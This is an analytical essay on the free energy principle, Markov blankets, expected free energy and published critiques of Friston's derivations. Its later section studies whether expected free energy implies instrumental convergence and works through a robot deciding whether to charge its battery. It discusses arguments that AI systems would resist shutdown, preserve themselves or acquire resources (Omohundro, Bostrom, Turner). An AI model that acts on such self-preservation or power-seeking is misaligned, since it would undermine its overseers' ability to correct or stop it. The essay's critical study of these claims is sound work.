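
For the blocks, Γ is 1 and Q is zero. The slope of ln p with respect to the inner temperature is b − 4i, which equals the flow in the third equation.

A system can climb the density without having a purpose, because its flow produces that density. A system is most often found where its flow takes it, so anything with a steady state flows, on average, towards the states it visits most. A marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking does this too.

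Physicists call a steady state "nonequilibrium" when it has this circulating part. Millidge and colleagues give the example of cream fully mixed into coffee. If someone keeps stirring, the mixture stays the same but the liquid keeps moving in one direction, and the stirring takes energy, as staying alive does. The blocks have no circulation and are at equilibrium, yet the rest of the derivation works for them too, so a system evidently doesn't have to be far from equilibrium to be read as making inferences.

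The zeros in the corners of the precision matrix make the middle temperature a Markov blanket. Once it is known, the outer and inner temperatures are independent; otherwise, their correlation is 0.22. Friston uses this independence to derive the marginal flow lemma. In the form the argument needs, the lemma is that the internal and active states climb a density that involves only the thing's own internal and blanket states. They therefore appear to lower the surprisal of those states without direct access to the outside.

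This step needs an assumption about the circulation as well as the density. Suppose we add 0.1 × (4i − b) to the equation for the outer block and subtract 0.1 × (2e − b) from the equation for the inner one. These terms are pure circulation, so the steady state does not change, and the inner and outer temperatures are still independent given the middle one. But each now directly influences the other. A boundary in the physical sense exists only if such terms are absent, and critics have since asked how often that is true of real systems.

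For any blanket value b, the steady state gives two things: a probability distribution for the outside and an average for the inside. In the example these are

expected external state = b/2, with variance 1/2

expected internal state = b/4.

The expected external state is therefore twice the expected internal state. An observer who knew only the average inner temperature could double it to get the best estimate of the outer temperature, with a variance of 1/2. In this sense, the average internal state represents a belief about the outside.

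The map from inside to outside exists only if any two blanket values that give the same internal average also give the same external average. If the inner block did not touch the middle one, its average temperature would be zero for every b. The expected outer temperature would still be b/2, so the inner average could not determine it. Friston also assumes that the map is smooth and that the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket.

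The last step is the free energy lemma, according to which the average internal state moves as if it were descending the variational free energy of the belief it stands for. Friston offers two versions. In the first, he defines the belief to be the exact posterior, so free energy equals surprisal. He has already shown that the flow reduces surprisal, so it also reduces free energy. He acknowledges that one could see this as a mathematical "sleight of hand".

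The second version takes the belief to be Gaussian, centred on the external state that the map assigns to the internal one. This is the Laplace assumption, which treats surprisal as a quadratic function near its lowest point. It is exact for the blocks, because everything about them is Gaussian. Take q to be a Gaussian belief about the outer temperature, with mean 2i and variance 1/2. Its free energy is

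F = (2i − b/2)² − ln p(b),

where the squared term is the divergence from the posterior. Half the downward slope of F with respect to i is b − 4i, the flow of the inner temperature once again. When the middle block is at b = 1, the values are as follows.

| Inner temperature | Mean of the belief about the outside | Divergence | F | Flow of the inner temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.682 | +1 |
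| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.432 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.682 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 3.682 | −3 |

A change in the internal states reduces only the divergence, so the surprisal stays at 1.432 in the warm room example. In the full version, active states also change in the direction that lowers the same free energy. Because they are part of the blanket, they can reduce the surprisal too, as the heater did.

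The inner block cools when it is hotter than expected from its neighbour's temperature. This is heat conduction, and by the free energy lemma it is also approximate Bayesian inference. Both descriptions are mathematically correct. The roles are reversible, because half the average outer temperature estimates the inner one. Millidge and colleagues observe that this symmetry is general, so any environment that a creature infers is also inferring the creature.

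The word "belief" has a further limit, because the map connects averages, while a real system's internal state at any given moment is noisy. Doubling the actual inner temperature at each moment to estimate the outer one would give a mean squared error of 1.5, whereas always guessing zero would give only 0.7. Friston assumes at one point that momentary internal states map to nearly the same place as their averages. This may be reasonable for a brain or a cell, if the fluctuations of its many parts cancel out, but it fails badly for a single block.

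### From living things to every "thing"

In 2013 Friston presented this as an account of life. In the 2019 monograph he attempted "a theory of every 'thing' that can be distinguished from other 'things'". To count as a thing, something needs a Markov blanket and a set of states it keeps returning to.

Friston uses a regress to explain what these states are states of. The states of a thing are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, whose states are mixtures of the blanket states of still smaller things, and so on without end. His example starts with a solar system, where a few numbers describing its surface can sum up each planet. A closer look at one planet shows weather and geography, then cities with their daily flow of commuters, then one commuter's brain, then neurons, then the structures inside a neuron. At each level, only the surfaces of things matter to the level above.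 Random fluctuations are also states of smaller things, ones that change too fast to follow.

The regress lets Friston avoid specifying what anything is ultimately made of and apply the same equations at every scale. He recovers the equations of quantum mechanics when the fluctuations are large, statistical mechanics for large numbers of small things, and classical mechanics for large things whose fluctuations average out. He and others developed the claim about quantum mechanics in separate work starting in 2021.

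Friston also calculated a mass for the cluster in the simulated soup. He treated its blanket as a ball rolling in a bowl that its surroundings gently rock, and worked out the mass from how it moved. He got 136 femtograms, which is about the mass of a very heavy virus or a light bacterium (a typical *E. coli* has a mass of 630 femtograms). He notes that this assumes the simulation's unit of speed is a nanometre per millisecond. With metres instead of nanometres, the cluster would weigh more than two tonnes. The exercise shows that the equations of classical mechanics can be fitted to the cluster, but the mass depends on the choice of units.

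A theory that covers everything needs a way to distinguish a rock from an animal. Friston calls a thing inert if its internal fluctuations cancel out and so do not affect its motion, as with a planet or a pendulum. Classical mechanics is enough to describe such things, and attributing beliefs to them adds nothing to the description. Active things, such as cells and people, have internal states that affect their behaviour. They also pass through many states before returning to familiar ones, whereas a rock on the dark side of the moon hardly changes.

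This is a difference of degree, and knowing that a thing has a Markov blanket is not enough to place it on the scale. It is also not enough to single out one thing to consider, because blankets nest. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells, and Friston thought in 2013 that the universe probably contained uncountably many Markov blankets. He asked whether that meant lifelike behaviour was everywhere. He tentatively answered that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, meaning that the blankets change little over time. But he saw that a petrified stone would pass the same test, and he added that organisms also move around among their possible states and act on their surroundings.

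The three blocks meet all the conditions of the free energy lemma, but nobody would call the inner one an agent. Anyone trying to identify agents would therefore have to start with further information about which boundaries matter and how the things inside them behave.

### Persistence as a premise

Friston derives inference from the assumption that a system persists. In the monograph he defends this assumption by arguing that systems that did not organise themselves would have dispersed before anyone could observe them.

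That explains why the things people observe have lasted until now, but it does not imply that they will continue to last. Studying the people at a reunion of ninety-year-olds can reveal a good deal about long life, but having reached ninety does not make any of them likely to reach a hundred.

Strictly speaking, a steady state lasts forever, so no organism is in one. Friston accepts that real systems are ergodic only locally, over a limited time. A steady state might be an adequate approximation for the decades of human adulthood, but it fails for the growth of an embryo and the last days of a fatal illness, when the distribution of bodily states is changing quickly.

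The blocks show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose that the inner block starts to generate heat, and generates more as it gets hotter, so that its equation becomes

di/dt = b + i + noise.

The temperatures now run away and there is no steady state. This does not contradict the free energy lemma, because the lemma's conditions no longer hold, but one could not have predicted the failure from the lemma. While the original equation held, the inner block resisted disturbance, cooling when it was too hot and warming when it was too cold. It did so because of how it lost heat, and once that changed, no other process brought the temperature back. An animal often has other processes. If it gets too hot it may sweat, and if that fails it may look for shade. Those abilities come from its particular physiology and behaviour, and one has to discover them by studying the animal.

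The derivation also assumes an intact blanket from the start, and Friston says plainly that it does not address the conditions under which blankets emerge. A later simulation study, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, investigated how small blankets assemble into larger ones. It began with subsystems that already had blankets and gave them "beliefs" about how they and other subsystems influence each other. The study may help to explain how cells form tissues, but it does not explain where the first blanket came from or what would repair it if it were damaged.

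In the conclusion to the 2013 paper, Friston calls the resulting self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". An organism does control its temperature, but the idea that it aims to minimise free energy is illusory.

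## From 2015: expected free energy and instrumental convergence

A person who is shivering can lower her free energy by turning on a heater. Deciding whether to pack a coat for next week is harder, because variational free energy takes an observation as its input and she has not yet observed next week's weather. In 2015 Friston and several colleagues proposed expected free energy, a score an agent can give a plan before knowing the result. The score is low if the agent expects the plan to produce outcomes it prefers and leave it with little uncertainty.

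Expected free energy entered the debate about advanced AI in 2022, when a contributor to an online AI alignment forum equated minimising it with instrumental convergence. Whether that is right depends on the terms that make up expected free energy.

### Risk and ambiguity

For each plan, the agent uses its generative model to predict the hidden states and the outcomes, q(s) and q(o). The expected free energy of the plan is

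G = KL(q(o) || C(o)) + E[H(o|s)],

where E stands for an average over what the agent predicts. The first term, risk, is the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the agent's prior preferences, C. The second, ambiguity, is the entropy that the outcomes would still have if the agent knew the hidden state.

Suppose a traveller reaches a fork and has no idea whether the village lies to the left or the right. She can ask only one of two people. A local standing in the rain knows the way, while a tourist under a shelter would guess. The traveller doesn't mind which answer she hears, but she would rather stay dry, so her preferences give 0.6 to dry outcomes and 0.4 to wet ones.

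As far as she can tell, each person is equally likely to say "left" or "right". If she asks the local, the risk is ln (0.5 / 0.2), or 0.916, because each of the two possible wet outcomes has a preferred probability of 0.2. The ambiguity is zero, because the true direction determines what the local will say. If she asks the tourist, the risk is 0.511, but the ambiguity is 0.693, the entropy of a coin toss.

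One can split the same quantity in another way:

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o) || q(s))].

The first part is the expected surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, which measures how far the outcome is expected to move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The second part is subtracted, so a plan from which the agent expects to learn more gets a lower score.

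| Whom she asks | Risk | Ambiguity | Surprisal under preferences | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The local | 0.916 | 0 | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| The tourist | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

She asks the local and gets wet. In many versions of the theory, she would instead choose each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), and so would ask the local 57% of the time.

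The formula puts information and comfort on the same scale. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question counts for 0.693 nats, as much as doubling an outcome's preferred probability. Her preferences make dry outcomes only 1.5 times as probable as wet ones, so getting the answer outweighs getting wet. If her preferences were 0.8 for dry and 0.2 for wet, the scores would be 1.609 for the local and 0.916 for the tourist, and she would stay under the shelter.

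The two splits agree exactly when the preferences concern outcomes and the agent infers the hidden state correctly. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the preferences over hidden states instead, and the second split then gives only a lower bound on the first. They compare the pull towards low ambiguity with a person who has lost her keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where she could see them. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness of this pull, since the keys may be somewhere else.

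### Compared with expected utility

An expected utility maximiser whose utility for each outcome is ln C(o) would ask the tourist, because asking the tourist has an expected utility of −1.204 and asking the local has one of −1.609. The preference part of G is expected utility with the sign reversed. If an agent knows the hidden state and can predict the outcome of every plan with certainty, the information gain is zero, and expected free energy and expected utility rank all plans identically.

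The difference is smaller than it looks in the traveller's case, because so far she has considered only the next minute. An expected utility maximiser that also considers the walk that follows may stand in the rain too, since it will certainly reach the village if it asks the local but has only an even chance if it asks the tourist. Information has always had this sort of value in expected utility theory, because it can improve a later decision. The information term in G adds a value that doesn't depend on any later decision. An active inference traveller with an evening to spare at the inn therefore has a reason to ask about roads she will never take, provided that her model includes them.

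Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a maze. An agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. One of the two top arms pays $1,000 for each turn spent there, and the other costs $1,000 a turn. A cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. They report that an active inference agent goes to the cue and then to the paying arm, ending with $1,000 for certain. In their account, every first move has an expected reward of zero for a reward maximiser, so it picks one at random and a quarter of the time wastes the move by staying in the middle.

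This reward maximiser looks only one move ahead. One that added up the rewards from both moves would never stay in the middle, because staying there earns nothing on average. Going to the cue first earns a certain $1,000, while trying a top arm straight away earns either $2,000 or nothing, which averages the same. Da Costa and colleagues say that active inference avoids this gamble because it is averse to risk, but that is hard to derive from the formula. In their maze the logarithms of the preferences are the rewards themselves, so an even chance of +1,000 and −1,000 has the same expected log preference as a certain zero. Both first moves also reveal where the money is, so by my reckoning of the terms they score the same.

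 A designer who wants a cautious agent has to write the caution into C.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximiser would behave just like their agent if the loss were $1,001 and the middle cost $1. They object that nobody could justify choosing $1,001 over $1,005. The objection to tuning rewards by hand is fair, but someone also has to choose the numbers in C.

### Where the formula comes from

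If expected free energy followed from the free energy principle, so would the preference for information built into it, and curiosity would be a consequence of persisting. The original argument for this derivation was a reductio. An agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, because otherwise it would choose plans that raise its free energy, which contradicts the premise that it minimises it. It must therefore favour plans with low future free energy.

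Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accepted that an agent might reason this way but denied that G is the free energy of the future. They wrote down the quantity that they thought deserved the name and set it beside G:

free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)].

Here p(o, s) is a generative model biased towards preferred outcomes. The formulas differ only in their first term, which is the belief after the outcome in the free energy of the future and the belief before it in G. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term is there "by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

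They also found that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, just as F is an upper bound on surprisal. G normally lies below expected surprisal, and an agent that lowers G by seeking information pushes it further below. In the traveller's case, the expected surprisal of asking the local is 1.609 and G is 0.916. The usual reason for minimising a free energy is that it holds surprisal down, and this reason therefore doesn't apply to G.

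Millidge and colleagues go further and say that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because one way of splitting the formula gives a term that increases with information gain. But that is only one term of the sum. With the traveller's numbers and exact inference, the total is the expected surprisal, so she would be indifferent to information rather than averse to it.

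As a replacement, they proposed the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, including both hidden states and outcomes. It becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so one quantity can serve for both perception and planning. It contains the same information gain term as G, but also a term that favours unpredictable outcomes, and in the traveller's case these two terms cancel.

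| Quantity to minimise | The local | The tourist | Whom she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 1.609 | 1.204 | the tourist |
| Expected free energy | 0.916 | 1.204 | the local |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.916 | 0.511 | the tourist |

The proposed replacement scores the tourist higher for being unpredictable, even though his answer is useless. Of the three, only G leads her to the person who knows the way, but the case for deriving it from variational inference is the weakest.

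### Two kinds of reply

Da Costa and colleagues reply by starting from physics instead of variational free energy. (Friston's derivation from paths of least action is a separate attempt, part of the revisions of the 2020s.) They consider "precise" agents, whose observations and actions are fully determined by the course of external events. They argue that people are precise, given a detailed enough description of their surroundings, because classical mechanics governs large bodies.

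The central identity takes two lines. Let a be a course of action, o the observations and s the course of external events. By the definition of conditional probability,

−ln P(a) = ln P(s|a) − ln P(s, a).

If s determines both o and a, then P(s, a) and P(s, o) are both equal to P(s), so one can replace the first with the second. Averaging gives

−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s, o)],

which has the form of an expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o) as the agent's preferences. A course of action with low expected free energy is then a probable one, and the reverse.

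The identity is correct, but the "preferences" in it are the probabilities of what happens when the agent behaves as it usually does. In this sense, a man who drinks himself to death prefers that path. Similarly, one can make any agent a perfect utility maximiser by assigning utility 1 to whatever it does. Da Costa and colleagues present the generality as an advantage, since it lets researchers rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the assumptions as active inference and compare the assumptions behind each one.

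Exploration poses another difficulty. If external events determine the observations, as the derivation of the formula assumes, the entropy of the observations given those events is zero. This eliminates ambiguity, one of the formula's two terms. An engineer can restore it by writing a coarser model with noisy observations, but the identity then no longer guarantees that G describes what the agent does.

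*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) offers a reason why large agents should be precise. When many small agents combine into a bigger one, their fast fluctuations average out, and the whole responds to its surroundings almost deterministically. Any uncertainty it still has is about the world, not its own workings, so it can act to reduce that uncertainty. This explains why a large agent could explore usefully, but it doesn't show that the agent must weigh information against its other preferences at the rate that G sets.

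The other kind of reply keeps variational free energy and changes the generative model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) stated the result as a theorem, and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, a later paper of the same title, developed and tested it. They add "epistemic priors" to the model, which make informative situations more probable from the start. One of them gives each hidden state a weight of

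exp(−H(o|s)).

For the traveller, standing beside the local has a weight of 1 and standing beside the tourist a weight of 0.5. Another epistemic prior favours plans that leave many future states possible. With these priors, minimising the ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model is the same as minimising the average G of the plans plus a complexity term, which penalises departures from what the agent's model predicts.

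Planning can therefore be the same kind of calculation as perception, which Millidge and colleagues had thought impossible for G. But the epistemic priors are unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the calculation is adjusting, whereas a prior normally expresses what an agent believes before the calculation starts. Nuijten and colleagues also chose these priors because they produce G. The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should have them, so it leaves open why an agent should seek information. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works. This extension needs more epistemic priors and a separate correction to stop the agent from gaining credit for acting at random.

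The epistemic priors do make a practical difference. Nuijten and colleagues ran 200 trials in a maze where a cue shows which of two arms holds a reward. The agent with these priors visited the cue and found the reward every time. Two versions without them never visited the cue, and found the reward 48% and 52% of the time.

A second maze added chance. The agent could take a small, safe reward or try for a large one, which required it to learn the right target and then react to wherever it landed. The agent with epistemic priors got the large reward in all 200 trials. An older active inference method that simulates its own future beliefs got it in 94% of trials. The standard method, which scores fixed sequences of actions, got it in 61%, because it can't account for changing its plan after seeing the cue.

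In a third test, the agent could see only the squares next to it and had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 89% of 100 trials with epistemic priors, and in 89% without them if a different fault was corrected. The fault is that planning by inference infers which actions would have led to success, and so tends to assume good luck. With neither the priors nor the correction, the agent succeeded in 4% of trials.

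Nuijten and colleagues call the priors necessary and sufficient for seeking information. The third test shows that the priors add nothing when an agent comes across the information it needs along the way. In the first two tests, none of the competitors without the priors could plan to go left or right depending on the cue. An expected utility maximiser that could plan this way would also have gone to the cue.

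### The claim of 2022

The idea of instrumental convergence predates its connection with active inference. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing machine would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) listed preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources as means to almost any end.

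Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can end up off, or running in any one of three places, and someone assigns each of the four outcomes a random value. Three times out of four, the best outcome will be one in which the machine is running. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in this way.

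In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more doubtful. He points out that the strong claim, that some means serve every goal, is false. An agent whose only wish is to die has no use for self-preservation, and one that wants to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible has no use for hoarding resources. He finds that, for an agent with randomly chosen desires, a plan is more likely to be rational if it leaves less to chance, keeps the agent's desires as they are or offers more choices later. These effects may be slight, and keeping choices open is not always the same as staying alive or gaining power.

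All these arguments derive the means to a goal from the goal itself and facts about the world. The 2022 claim is more direct. An active inference agent acts, for as long as it exists, to keep itself in predictable and preferred conditions. Over a long enough future, it will do better if it survives, predicts accurately and can carry out its plans. On this argument, instrumental convergence amounts to minimising expected free energy.

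This is plausible for animals, because evolution has given them preferences for the conditions that keep them alive, such as a body temperature of about 37 °C. But a machine's preferences come from its designers or its training, and they might concern anything.

### A robot that may charge its battery

Suppose a robot can charge its battery before starting work. If it does, it has a 98% chance of still running at the end of the day, compared with 60% if it doesn't. It will observe the outcome exactly, so there is no ambiguity and G equals the risk.

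| Prior preferences | G if it charges | G if it skips | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 running, 0.05 off | 0.012 | 0.556 | charges |
| 0.05 running, 0.95 off | 2.839 | 1.145 | skips |
| 0.9 task done, 0.1 not done | 0.002 | 0.426 | charges |

The first robot charges because its designers gave it a preference for running. Survival is itself one of its goals, so this is not instrumental convergence. The second robot has the opposite preference and runs down its battery, and it minimises expected free energy just as the first does.

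The third robot has no preference about running, only about completing a task. It completes the task 90% of the time if it is still running and never if it is not. Charging raises the chance of success from 54% to 88.2%, so it charges. This is instrumental convergence in Omohundro's sense, and it depends on the task getting done only if this robot is running. If a second robot took over whenever the first was off, and did the job equally well, the task would be done 90% of the time whether or not the first robot charged. Both plans would then score zero, and the first robot would have no reason to charge.

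An expected utility maximiser with ln C as its utility would make the same three choices, but the agreement is partly coincidental. Suppose a robot's preferences are 0.8 for running and 0.2 for off. The maximiser charges, as it would for any preference for running above 0.5. The active inference robot skips charging, because its risk is 0.153 if it charges and 0.105 if it skips. Risk measures the mismatch between two distributions, and by this measure a 60% chance of running matches the preferred 80% more closely than a 98% chance does. With these odds, the active inference robot charges only if its preference for running is above about 0.82.

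The same effect limits how hard the robot works to survive. For the first robot in the table, a perfect charger that guarantees it will keep running scores 0.051, which is worse than the ordinary charger's 0.012. This limit might appeal to people who worry about machines pursuing their goals without restraint, but it disappears if the designers set the preference at 0.999999.

A robot with no preference among outcomes may still act to survive, depending on how its designers list those outcomes. If the list is "running" and "off", an indifferent robot gives each a probability of 0.5. Charging scores 0.595 and skipping scores 0.020, so the robot chooses the lower score and skips. If the list is instead "off" and nine rooms in which the robot might be running, it gives each of the ten outcomes a probability of 0.1. Assuming a running robot is equally likely to end up in any of the rooms, charging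 scores 0.051 and skipping scores 0.311, so the robot charges. It is still indifferent among the listed outcomes, but nine of the ten involve running. The counting argument of Turner and colleagues works in a similar way, and it applies here because of how the designers described the outcomes.

### How far ahead to look

The robot above plans one day ahead. If it instead planned only one hour ahead and its battery lasted two hours, charging would make no difference to any outcome it considers, so even the task-minded robot would have no reason to charge. Survival becomes a useful means only when the plan extends far enough for failure to survive to matter.

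The formula does not determine how far ahead an agent should plan. Da Costa and colleagues treat this horizon as part of the generative model that someone specifies for the agent, and Millidge and colleagues use a finite horizon to avoid infinite sums. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that practical tasks are usually bounded in scope and duration. If so, a short horizon might often be enough.

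The 2022 argument needs a long horizon. It suggests that the natural horizon is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI system might have no end, but notes that the sum would then diverge. Suppose the first robot charges every day, has a 98% chance of surviving each day and can't restart once it is off. Its chance of still running is 49% after 35 days and keeps falling towards zero. Eventually each day adds nearly 3.0 to the total, because the robot is almost certainly off, a state to which it gives a preferred probability of only 0.05. A robot that never charges reaches the same daily figure within a fortnight, so over an endless lifetime both totals are infinite.

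According to the argument, an agent needn't compute the total, because it can still improve by learning to plan accurately further into the future and to carry out its plans. But an infinite total has no gradient to follow, so the agent needs a finite substitute, and different substitutes can rank the plans differently. If the agent gives less weight to later days, charging is the better plan because its score is lower every day. If it compares long-run daily averages, the two plans tie because both settle at 3.0, and the robot has no reason to charge. The formula doesn't determine which of these rules to use, just as it doesn't determine the preferences.

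### Curiosity and empowerment

In a March 2026 preprint, Kapelko tried to connect active inference with instrumental goals more systematically. He defines an agent as a system that balances curiosity, the pursuit of situations it predicts badly, against empowerment, the greatest amount of information its actions can carry about its future state. A third term represents the goals of any optimisers that formed inside the system during training.

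He then takes six instrumental goals from the AI safety literature and assigns each to one or both of the main terms.

| Instrumental goal | Where Kapelko places it |
|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | empowerment |
| Acquiring resources | empowerment |
| Improving oneself | either |
| Better technology | either |
| Avoiding counterfeit rewards | either |
| Self-preservation | both |

Kapelko reports that he found no instrumental goal that the scheme could not describe, and he calls this empirical evidence in the abstract. He classified the goals in the table by inspection and did not derive self-preservation from the formula. Three of the six entries could go under either heading, so it is hard to think of a goal that would not have fit. He says that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and that nobody has a complete list of instrumental goals to check it against.

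Empowerment also differs from expected free energy, G. A robot that can reach any of nine rooms has an empowerment of ln 9, or 2.197 nats, and a robot that is off has none. A system that maximised empowerment would therefore charge its battery even if its designers had given it a preference for being off. It would seek to survive because survival is built into the definition of an agent, whereas under G, whether a system seeks to survive depends on its preferences, C.

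The formula has a more basic problem. Kapelko says that agency arises in a system that minimises a weighted sum of the terms, but one of those terms is empowerment, which he treats as a quantity to be maximised. Unless its weight is negative, which he doesn't say, minimising the sum would make the system as powerless as possible. He also argues that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously in large models because the sum is smooth and convex, and so easy to optimise. He gives an argument for smoothness but none for convexity.

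## From 2020: objections to the boundaries and the derivation, and the revisions

The claim that everything with a boundary already behaves like an agent minimising expected free energy depends on a derivation from physics. Engineers can use expected free energy without that derivation, because they build their agents to minimise it. From 2020 onwards, researchers tested the derivation on systems small enough to solve exactly, and several steps failed. Friston and his colleagues first added conditions, and later rebuilt the argument using probabilities of whole trajectories.

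### Two definitions of a blanket

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) went through Friston's 2013 argument step by step, starting with the definition of a Markov blanket. Friston had required that internal and external states not directly influence each other. Later papers required that they be statistically independent given the blanket states. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither requirement implies the other.

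One of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples has four variables, one each for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. The outside and the inside don't directly influence each other, but at the steady state they have a correlation of 0.15 even after conditioning on the sensory and active variables. When one coupling strength is varied and the other is held fixed, this correlation vanishes only at a few isolated values.

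The row of three metal blocks shows how this can happen. In the original version, neighbouring blocks affected each other equally. Suppose a heat pump now doubles the outer block's effect on the middle one:

db/dt = 2e − 2b + i + noise.

The outer and inner blocks still don't touch, but their correlation given the middle block's temperature is now −0.03 instead of zero. The middle block's present temperature doesn't fully record the heat that has passed through it, and the inner block retains some effects of earlier heat flow. When neighbours affect each other equally, those effects cancel exactly.

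Biehl and colleagues also disproved the 2013 form of the free energy lemma, in which the belief depends only on the current internal states. Some systems satisfy both definitions of a blanket but have no belief of the required kind. In others, a suitable belief exists but can be arbitrarily far from the true posterior. Friston had argued that the divergence between the two must stay constant as the internal and active states change, and concluded that it was zero, its minimum, but this doesn't follow because a constant divergence can have other values.

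Later papers replaced the actual internal state with its average or most likely value for a given blanket state. The counterexamples do not apply to that version, but Biehl and colleagues point out that the blanket state alone determines this value, so it cannot carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. It is then unclear why the inside, rather than the boundary, should be said to hold the belief.

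In reply to an early draft, Friston and colleagues said that some of these observations were correct but that none refuted the principle. They conceded that the early papers had failed to state that the principle applies only where both definitions hold. They then described a form of motion that satisfies both, in which no circulation links the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones.

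This form still allows circulation between the outside and the senses, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air, and between the inside and the actions, as in the rhythms that drive breathing. Biehl and colleagues also show that if these kinds of circulation are forbidden too, the four groups form a chain from outside to senses to actions to inside. The senses can then influence the inside only through the actions, so Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still the right names.

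The reply preserves the lemma by restricting it to systems that have both a boundary and the right pattern of circulation across it. It gives no measure of how often real systems have that pattern.

### Average motion and the motion of an average

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for that measure in the simplest systems that could qualify. These were linear, weakly coupled and out of equilibrium, and allowed exact calculation. A blanket and the required pattern of circulation occurred together only in a very narrow range of parameters, which excluded most asymmetries between perception and action. The heat pump has a small asymmetry of this kind. Living things have far larger ones, such as a lizard's relation to the sun, which affects the lizard but is not affected by it.

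Aguilera and colleagues conjecture that nonlinear systems will do worse because their parts are more interdependent. Defenders later argued that larger systems do better.

Their other objection applies even when every condition holds. Take the original blocks, without the pump, at all the moments when the middle block is at b = 1. The inner temperature i then averages 0.25, so its average rate of change, b − 4i, is zero. But the middle block is cooling at an average rate of 1.25. Since the average inner temperature for a given b is b/4, that average is falling at a rate of 0.31, even though the inner temperature's average rate of change is zero.

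Several core papers on the free energy principle treat the two as equal. Aguilera and colleagues argue that this ignores a system's history, because averaging over every occasion on which b = 1 discards how the system got there. They compare it to knowing that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal, with its particular past, will do next.

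Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some minimal notes on notation and minima*, accepted the mathematics. They traced the confusion to a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston, which had left out the brackets that mark an average, and said that the theory does not depend on the equation as printed. They rejected a further complaint, that the slope of the free energy is a poor guide to how external states move. They argued that such guidance was never part of the theory, because two quantities can share a resting point and differ everywhere else. Similarly, water in a pond can flow straight to the centre or circle around it. The water at the centre is still in both cases, but a floating leaf reaches it only in the first.

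The defence is sound, but it limits the theory considerably, because predicting how an agent will behave after a disturbance requires knowing the path it takes as well as the state it settles into.

### Large systems and leaky blankets

Blankets may be rare only in small systems. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) gives the exact condition under which the absence of direct influence between inside and outside produces a blanket in a linear system. For each remaining state k, the strength of the circulation between k and the outside is multiplied by the entry for k and the inside in the precision matrix. The blanket exists if and only if these products add up to zero, which they always do when there is no circulation between different states.

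In a large system most of the products may be zero anyway, since each part circulates with only a few others and depends statistically on only a few others. Suppose each of the two lists has five non-zero entries, placed at random. The chance that no place is non-zero in both lists is 19% if the lists have 20 places and 98% if they have 1,000.

But the entries in real systems are not placed at random. Physical interactions are mostly local, and a molecule in a thin membrane has neighbours on both sides. It may circulate with the fluid outside and also depend on the chemistry inside, and this overlap destroys the blanket. The random calculation is most reassuring about parts that are far apart, where the blanket was not in doubt. Heins and Da Costa say that the assumption of locality depends on one's prior view of real systems, and they leave checking it to future work. Nonlinear systems also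 require the assumption that the circulation between two states does not depend on a third.

Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, is more confident. He cites a proof by Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The proof uses a weaker definition of a blanket, which allows leakage. A "blanket index" measures this leakage. The index is zero for a perfect blanket and tends to zero as systems get larger.

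A small leak is harmless for modelling, since a model that ignored the correlation of −0.03 in the pumped blocks would lose almost no accuracy. The result is more of a problem for identifying agents. If almost every way of dividing a large system gives something close to a blanket, then having one does not distinguish a whole cat from its left half.

### Boundaries in models and in the world

More fundamentally, philosophers questioned whether a blanket is a boundary at all. In the rain diagram, the blanket of "rain" consists of the clouds, the wet pavement and the street-cleaning lorry, which do not enclose the rain. The blanket also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If humidity is added as a step between clouds and rain, it replaces the clouds in the blanket.

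In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and three co-authors distinguish a "Pearl blanket", a set of variables that helps someone analyse a model, from a "Friston blanket", a supposed physical boundary such as the edge of an organism. They argue that free energy theorists often establish that a model has a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions about a Friston blanket.

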